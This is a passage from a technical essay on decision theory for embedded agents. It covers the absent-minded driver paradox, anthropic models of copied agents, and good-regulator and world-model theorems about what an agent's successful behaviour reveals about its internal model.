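(8p − 6p²) / (1 + p)

This is highest at about p = 0.53, where the driver earns only 1.28 per trip. A comment on the online essay explains that the formula goes wrong by counting a trip past both exits twice, although the driver is paid for it only once.

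The formula is right for bets the driver makes separately at each exit. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) describes a passenger in a car that turns off with probability 1/2 at each of two exits. Before the trip, the passenger assigns a probability of 1/4 to reaching the end of the road. At an exit, the passenger assigns it 1/3, despite having learned only what was already certain.

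Suppose a ticket costs $30 and pays $100 if the car reaches the end. A passenger who buys one ticket before each trip loses $5 per trip on average, but a passenger who buys one at every exit gains $5 per trip on average. Buying at every exit does better because the passenger always holds two winning tickets when the car reaches the end, while half of all trips end after the passenger has bought only one losing ticket.

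Beliefs that count trips instead of stops can lead to losing bets. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to take either of two roads. One road has a single stop and the other has two, and all three stops look the same. A traveller who divides each road's probability among its stops gives the short road a probability of 1/2. At every stop, this traveller would accept a bet that wins $1.10 on the short road and loses $1 on the long one. But the long road has two stops, so the traveller loses $2 there, and loses an average of 45 cents per trip. Piccione and Rubinstein, who devised this example, still consider both kinds of belief reasonable.

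Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, showed students a series of small road maps on a handheld computer and had them match letters at the same time, so that they would forget which maps they had already seen. Each map appeared twice, once for each exit. A substantial number of students behaved as the paradox describes. This suggests that the paradox affects how people choose, but it doesn't settle how they should choose.

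### When one agent becomes several

The driver meets the same situation twice, but a program can be in the same situation many times at once, because someone can copy it. *Naturalized induction* lists self-replication among the cases that a theory of embedded learning has to handle. An *anthropic Markov decision process* is a simple model of copying. An action in it can lead to several new states, rather than one as in an ordinary Markov decision process, with a separate copy of the agent in each. Every copy remembers the whole history that led to it.

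The fraction of these copies that remember an outcome need not match how often that outcome physically occurs. Suppose 1,000 robots each toss a fair coin, and each robot that sees heads becomes ten robots at the next step. Right after the toss, about half of the robots have seen heads. One step later, about 5,000 robots remember heads and about 500 remember tails, so a robot picked at random remembers heads with a probability of about 91%, even though the coin is fair.

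In this example, the right probability for heads depends on when we ask. The probability can also keep changing, as in a process with two states, 0 and 1. A robot in state 0 moves to state 1. A robot in state 1 becomes two robots, one in each state. If we start with one robot in state 0, the population develops as follows.

| Step | Histories, one robot each | Share that begin 011 |
|---|---|---|
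| 1 | 01 | – |
| 2 | 010, 011 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0101, 0110, 0111 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 01010, 01011, 01101, 01110, 01111 | 3/5 |

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives the beginning 011 one fixed probability. If that probability is 1/2, it is right for a typical robot at step 2 but wrong at step 3, because the later copying changes how common an earlier event is among the robots that remember it. In an ordinary environment, the probability of a percept can't depend on what happens afterwards.

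We filled in the table by making each robot's memory part of its state and then calculating the share of robots in every state at every step. This gives an outside observer a different distribution for each step, but it doesn't give a robot a single hypothesis about its own history that it could learn and keep using.

In this example, though, such a hypothesis exists in the long run. The shares in the table settle at about 0.618, so a robot could assume that state 1 leads to state 1 with that probability. The same method works for any process with finitely many states if the agent has no choice of action and every state can eventually lead to every other.

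Counting copies of an agent fails to predict what it will see next when the agent can act. Suppose action *c* puts a robot in state 0 or 1 with equal probability. Action *a* then duplicates every robot in state 0, while action *b* duplicates every robot in state 1. If 100 robots choose *c* and then *a*, about 100 robots end up in state 0 and 50 in state 1, so about two thirds of them remember that *c* led to state 0. If they choose *b* instead, only about one third do. The probability that a typical robot should assign to the result of *c* therefore depends on what the robots do next, whereas in an ordinary environment later actions don't affect the probability of an earlier percept.

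One proposed solution uses *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory in which a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions and the agent prepares for the worst of them. An imagined adversary picks a time and guesses the agent's policy up to then. The adversary simulates the population under that policy, picks one robot at random and shows the agent that robot's percepts in order. If the agent departs from the guessed policy, or if the chosen time passes, the agent gets the highest possible reward. Because the adversary wants the agent to do badly, it has to guess correctly.

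This hypothesis fits what a typical robot has seen at any time, because the adversary could have picked that time. It would also fit if some copies counted for more than others, so the agent wouldn't have to decide how to count them. But the argument assumes that the agent can learn the hypothesis, and it is only a conjecture that the robots would then do as well as possible on average.

The model can't describe an agent whose memory someone erases, because in the model every robot remembers its full history. This simplification is deliberate. A fuller version would make memory part of the state and let the policy depend on what the robot currently remembers.

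The model also measures success by how well a typical robot does late in the process, which may not be what the agent cares about. Suppose one player in 100 wins a lottery, and the winner becomes 99 robots. Half of all the robots then remember winning. The copying has greatly improved the average result if each robot values only its own history, but it has achieved nothing if the robots care about the total prize money.

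## Does good behaviour show that the agent has a model of its world?

An observer can usually see what an agent does more easily than what it knows. It may seem that an agent must contain some description of its surroundings to cope well with them. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to prove this for regulators, which are systems that keep something else in order, such as thermostats and air traffic controllers. Their theorem establishes much less than the paper's title suggests, but later researchers have proved more precise results about what an observer can conclude from an agent's success.

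### Why the original proof falls short

In Conant and Ashby's setting, a system's state and a regulator's action together determine an outcome. A regulator is optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcome, which makes the outcome as predictable as possible. By this standard, a regulator that always produces the same disastrous outcome is also optimal.

Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state of the system. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes chose an action leading to one outcome and sometimes an action leading to another. If it instead always chose the action whose outcome is more common overall, the entropy of the outcomes would fall, which is impossible because the regulator was already optimal. So in any given state, an optimal regulator chooses only between actions with the same outcome, and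 the simplest one always picks the same action. Its action is then a function of the system's state, and they call such a regulator a model. They concede that some optimal regulators are not models in this sense, because they choose at random between equivalent actions.

Being a function of the state is a very weak requirement. Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator that only copies its input would meet it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) add in *General agents contain world models* that a regulator that does the same thing in every state would too. For example, if one button always returns a machine to its starting position, a regulator that presses it at every step counts as a model of the machine, however complicated the machine is. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's true state, so it never has to work out the state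 from percepts.

*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to outcomes that depend partly on chance. In Wentworth's larger change, the regulator receives only some data about the state and maximises expected reward. Two sets of data that give the same belief state have the same best action, so the simplest optimal regulator acts as if it had first calculated its belief state, though it may reach the same actions in some other way.

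Wentworth adds a delay between learning and acting to show that an agent must store its beliefs. Suppose the Tiger agent hears its reports today and can keep only a short note until tomorrow, when someone will offer it a ticket that pays 1 point if the tiger is on the left. If the price is always 0.5, the note only has to record which side is more likely. If the price could be anything between 0 and 1, the note has to record the probability itself. At a price of 0.9, the agent should buy the ticket if the probability is 0.97 but not if it is 0.85. Different beliefs therefore require different notes. Histories that lead to the same belief require the same decision at every price, so the shortest adequate note doesn't distinguish them and is equivalent to the belief state.

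This argument works only if the agent decides optimally, stores as little as possible, and faces a wide enough range of later decisions that any two different beliefs require different choices in at least one of them. An agent with enough memory could store every report and perform just as well.

### Beliefs that an observer attributes

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) use a different idea of a model, in which a regulator has a model if an observer can consistently describe it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them.

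In this setup, the agent and environment are two connected deterministic machines. An agent in state *z* takes the action π(*z*). The environment responds by moving from state *s* to *s*′ and producing an observation *o*, and the agent then moves to a new state *z*′ that depends on *z* and *o*. Each pair (*z*, *s*) therefore leads to exactly one next pair (*z*′, *s*′).

The observer chooses a *good set* G of pairs. It can describe the environment, as when a thermostat keeps a room warm, or the agent, as when an animal keeps its own body warm. The agent is a good regulator in the objective sense if there is a *regulating set* K with three properties:

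- K contains at least one pair;
- every pair in K is also in G;
- every pair in K leads to another pair in K.

Once the agent and environment are in K, they never leave it, so they stay in the good set forever.

Suppose a thermostat has two states, "on" and "off". At each step, the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat's sensor then reads "cold" at 19 degrees or below, "mild" at 20 and "warm" at 21 or above. "Cold" turns the heater on, "warm" turns it off and "mild" leaves it as it is. If the good set is every pair of a thermostat state and a temperature from 19 to 21, it contains six pairs. Two of these lead out of the set in one step, because a heater that is on at 21 degrees warms the room to 22, and one that is off at 19 lets it cool to 18. The other four pairs, "on" at 19 or 20 degrees and "off" at 20 or 21, form a regulating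 set.

The observer can now read beliefs from this set. In state *z*, the agent "believes" that the environment is in one of the states

B(z) = {s : (z, s) is in K}

When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the temperature is 19 or 20. These beliefs must change as a reasonable person's would. B(z′) must include every state that the action could lead to from a state in B(z) and that fits the observation. It may also include others, because Virgo and colleagues allow the agent to forget.

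| Heater | Believed temperature | Reading | Temperatures that fit the reading | Heater afterwards | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 or 20 | Mild | 20 | On | 19 or 20 |
| On | 19 or 20 | Warm | 21 | Off | 20 or 21 |
| Off | 20 or 21 | Mild | 20 | Off | 20 or 21 |
| Off | 20 or 21 | Cold | 19 | On | 19 or 20 |

This is like updating a belief state, except that each state is simply possible or impossible and has no probability.

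The observer can also attribute a goal. When the agent is in state *z*, its goal is met if the environment is in one of the states

N(z) = {s : (z, s) is in G}

An agent is a good regulator in the subjective sense if its beliefs update consistently, at least one B(z) is not empty, and every B(z) is contained in N(z). So the agent always "believes" that its goal is being met, and no observation it considers possible would change that belief.

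Virgo and colleagues prove that the objective and subjective definitions are equivalent when the attributed model is the true environment. The three conditions match one by one:

- Every pair in K leads to another pair in K exactly when every *s* in B(z) leads to an s′ in B(z′), which is what consistent updating requires.
- K contains a pair exactly when some B(z) contains a state.
- K is contained in G exactly when each B(z) is contained in N(z).

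The proof is short because B and N are K and G sorted by agent state. It doesn't use Conant and Ashby's assumptions about simplicity or full knowledge of the state, but Virgo and colleagues consider it unclear how to extend the proof to environments that involve chance.

### A doorstop and a detective

The theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has one state, does one thing and senses nothing, so an observer always has to attribute the same belief to it, namely that the world is somewhere in the regulating set, however complicated that set is.

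A detective is at the other extreme. Suppose there are eight suspects and each clue rules out half of those who remain. The detective's state changes with every clue, and the attributed beliefs narrow from eight suspects to four, then two, then one. Here the observer can learn something from the attributed model about how the detective solves the case. Most systems are somewhere in between. Virgo and colleagues do not yet have a measure of how trivial a model is.

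Conant and Ashby concluded that a designer has to build a model to build a good regulator. The doorstop and the walking machine that needs no controller are good reasons to reject this conclusion.

The beliefs also depend on the observer's choices. If the observer widens the good set to temperatures from 18 to 22, the largest regulating set grows to eight pairs. An observer who uses it will say that the same thermostat, with its heater on, believes the temperature is anywhere from 18 to 21. The smaller set is still a regulating set, and nothing about the thermostat favours either set, so the observer could equally well keep the more precise beliefs.

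The attributed model doesn't have to be the true environment. Suppose someone disconnects the heater and the room cools to 10 degrees. The observer can still attribute the old model to the thermostat, which then "believes" that the temperature is 19 or 20. This is consistent because a "cold" reading is impossible under the old model while the heater is on, and the definition of consistency places no condition on beliefs after an impossible reading. The theorem guarantees only that an observer can use the true environment as the model of a successful regulator, and sometimes a simpler model would be more useful.

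Biehl and Virgo, in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), set a stricter standard. The beliefs attributed to a system must be probabilities that follow Bayes' rule, and the system's actions must be optimal given those beliefs.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, give a reason to doubt that behaviour could show whether an agent has a model of its world. They prove that a policy is deterministic exactly when it is the only best policy for some environment and goal. Every deterministic policy qualifies because an environment can be built that might produce any sequence of observations and offers a chance of success at each step for as long as the agent follows that policy. Any other policy has a lower chance of success there. A random policy can't be the only best one, because without a limit on memory some deterministic policy always does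 at least as well.

A stopped clock is therefore perfectly rational for some goal. The equivalence can fail when memory is limited. For example, the absent-minded driver's only optimal policy without memory is a random one.

### Recovering the rules from the agent's choices

An observer can learn much more from an agent that succeeds at many different goals. Richens and colleagues prove that the observer can work out the environment's true transition probabilities from such an agent's choices.

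The assumptions are that the agent sees the state, that there are finitely many states, that the environment's rules never change and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent has at least two actions and never acts at random. It receives a goal, which is a sequence of sub-goals such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent can be built or trained in any way.

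For example, suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it with probability 0.3. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can start with action L, in which case the door must open on at most *r* of the agent's next 100 pushes, or with action R, in which case the door must open on more than *r* of them. The agent can close the door between pushes. When *r* is 29, the door has about a 54% chance of opening more than 29 times, so an optimal agent starts with R. When *r* is 30, the door has about a 55% chance of opening at most 30 times, so the agent starts with L. The observer sees the agent switch from R to L at 30 and estimates the probability that a push opens the door as 30/100.

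By repeating this for every state, action and next state, the observer recovers all of the transition probabilities. If *p* is the true value, the error is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each push uses two sub-goals and the first action uses one, so 100 pushes require a depth of 201. If δ is 0.1, the error for the door is at most 0.05. But for an event with a probability of 0.001, the limit on the error is about 0.003, three times the probability. The agent can therefore meet the standard while knowing almost nothing about rare events.

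An agent that only has to achieve goals at the next step may not need to know the transition probabilities. If pushing sometimes opens a closed door and waiting never does, the agent should push when it wants the door open and wait when it wants it closed, whether pushing works 10% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, an observer cannot put any limits on the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices.

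They also tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the worst-case guarantee didn't apply, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. The average error shrank in proportion to 1/√n, as in the formula.

The recovered probabilities are the true ones because the agent actually succeeds at its goals. If an observer assumed only that the agent chooses well according to its own model, which may be false, the same method would recover that model instead. In both cases, Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy contains the information in the model, not that the agent plans with it.

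### Agents that can't see the state

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the method to agents that act at random, provided δ is below 1/2. The method requires this limit because an agent that tossed a coin between L and R would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing.

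For deterministic agents that see the state, Cifuentes also finds simpler goals that reveal the same information. The observer might ask the agent to choose between one opening and three failures in a row. For the stiff door, the failures are more likely (0.343 against 0.3). With four failures instead of three, the opening is more likely (0.3 against 0.240). An optimal agent's two choices show that the probability of opening lies between 0.276 and 0.318.

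Cifuentes then proves that the guarantee for agents that act at random still holds when they can't see the state. The goals have no time limit, so after its first action the agent can move at random until it has pushed the door 100 times, without needing to know where it is. It only needs to know the probability that a push opens the door, which it uses to choose its first action.

The result holds even if all states look the same, which is surprising because an agent can't detect differences that never affect its percepts. It holds because the goals refer to true states, so the agent can succeed without ever finding out that it has. The agent could not have learned the probability from its observations. Someone who saw the states must have supplied it or rewarded the agent for its successes during training. The theorem therefore concerns what a competent agent must contain, and it doesn't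 show that an agent that learns only from its own actions and percepts could become competent. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to observations, an agent in such a world could be optimal without knowing any of the transition probabilities.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses tasks that do refer only to observations. Each task is a bet on a test like those in predictive state representations, such as whether the agent will hear "left" twice if it listens twice. The agent bets yes or no, the actions follow, and it wins if it was right. Its regret is the fraction of the best possible chance of winning that it gives up:

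regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

Here *w* is the probability that the agent makes the worse bet, and *m* is the distance between the test's true probability and 1/2. Always making the worse bet gives a regret of 0.89 if the true probability is 0.9, but only 0.04 if it is 0.51. An agent with low average regret must therefore usually make the better bet on tests whose true probability is far from 1/2. If half of the tests have a true probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, and the agent's average regret is 0.02, it makes the worse bet on at most 4.5% of those tests. Unlike Richens and colleagues, Nayebi doesn't require the agent to do well on every task.

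Low regret also limits what the agent can forget. Suppose its memory is the same after two histories, but a test has a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. The agent has to bet with the same probabilities after both, but the better bet differs, so its two probabilities of making the worse bet add up to 1. Its average regret on this test is then at least 0.44. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) also studies memory, in agents that aren't told which task or environment they face and have to infer it from their own history and remember it.

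Yes-or-no bets show only whether a probability is above or below 1/2. Nayebi constructs two worlds in which the best bet on every test is the same but some of the probabilities differ. To recover the probabilities, the observer can let the agent choose between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, much like the tickets with different prices. With *K* evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error is at most

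2 × (average regret) + 1/(4K²)

With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. An average regret of 0.02 raises this limit to about 0.21.

These probabilities concern the agent's future percepts, not the hidden states behind them. The robot in the corridor with two identical ends could win every bet it should win without knowing which end it was facing. The conclusion also depends on the tasks. Nayebi's tasks are themselves predictions, so an agent must predict well to succeed at them. An agent with a single ordinary task, like Ivanov's four-node counter, may need to predict much less.

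Even an observer who recovers the exact transition probabilities doesn't learn what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi imagines two worlds in which the next state, 0 or 1, depends on a hidden coin toss. In the first world, the coin alone decides. In the second, action 0 leaves the coin's result as it is, and action 1 reverses it. The transition probabilities are the same in both worlds, because each action leads to each state half the time. But suppose the agent took action 0 and reached state 1. Action 1 would also have led to state 1 in the first world, but to state 0 in the second.

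### A table that acts like an agent

Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, asks when good behaviour implies that a system is organised like an agent. Under Altair's working definition, such a system has three parts: a model of the world that improves with experience, a planner that uses the model to predict the results of actions, and some representation of the system's values, which it uses to choose between those results.

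The obvious difficulty is a lookup table that lists an action for every possible sequence of observations. It can copy any agent's behaviour exactly without planning or working anything out. It would also pass the tests that Richens and colleagues and Nayebi use, if it had entries for all of their goals. Their methods depend only on the agent's choices, so an observer would recover the same probabilities from the table as from the agent it copied. Both contain this information, but the table spreads it over a vast number of separate entries.

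Altair therefore suggests limiting the length of the policy's description. The table grows exponentially with the number of steps, so a limit rules it out but allows shorter policies that behave in the same way. Whatever makes a policy's shorter description possible is part of that policy's structure. The limit can't be too strict, since there are many things a ten-line program can't do. Altair proposes setting it no lower than the length of some policy that has the structure of an agent.

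Short policies can also succeed without this structure if their task is narrow enough. In a maze without loops, a robot that always follows the left-hand wall will reach the exit. The seven-node controller for the Tiger problem is short and optimal, but its designer did all the planning. Altair proposes testing each policy in many different environments. This also exposes lookup tables, because a finite table has no entries for situations its designer didn't include.

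Altair hopes for a theorem that gives the least amount of agent structure a policy can have, given its length, its performance and how long it has run. Nobody has proved such a theorem, and Altair has not yet defined "amount of agent structure" precisely enough to state one. Some policies may perform perfectly in the long run with no agent structure at all.
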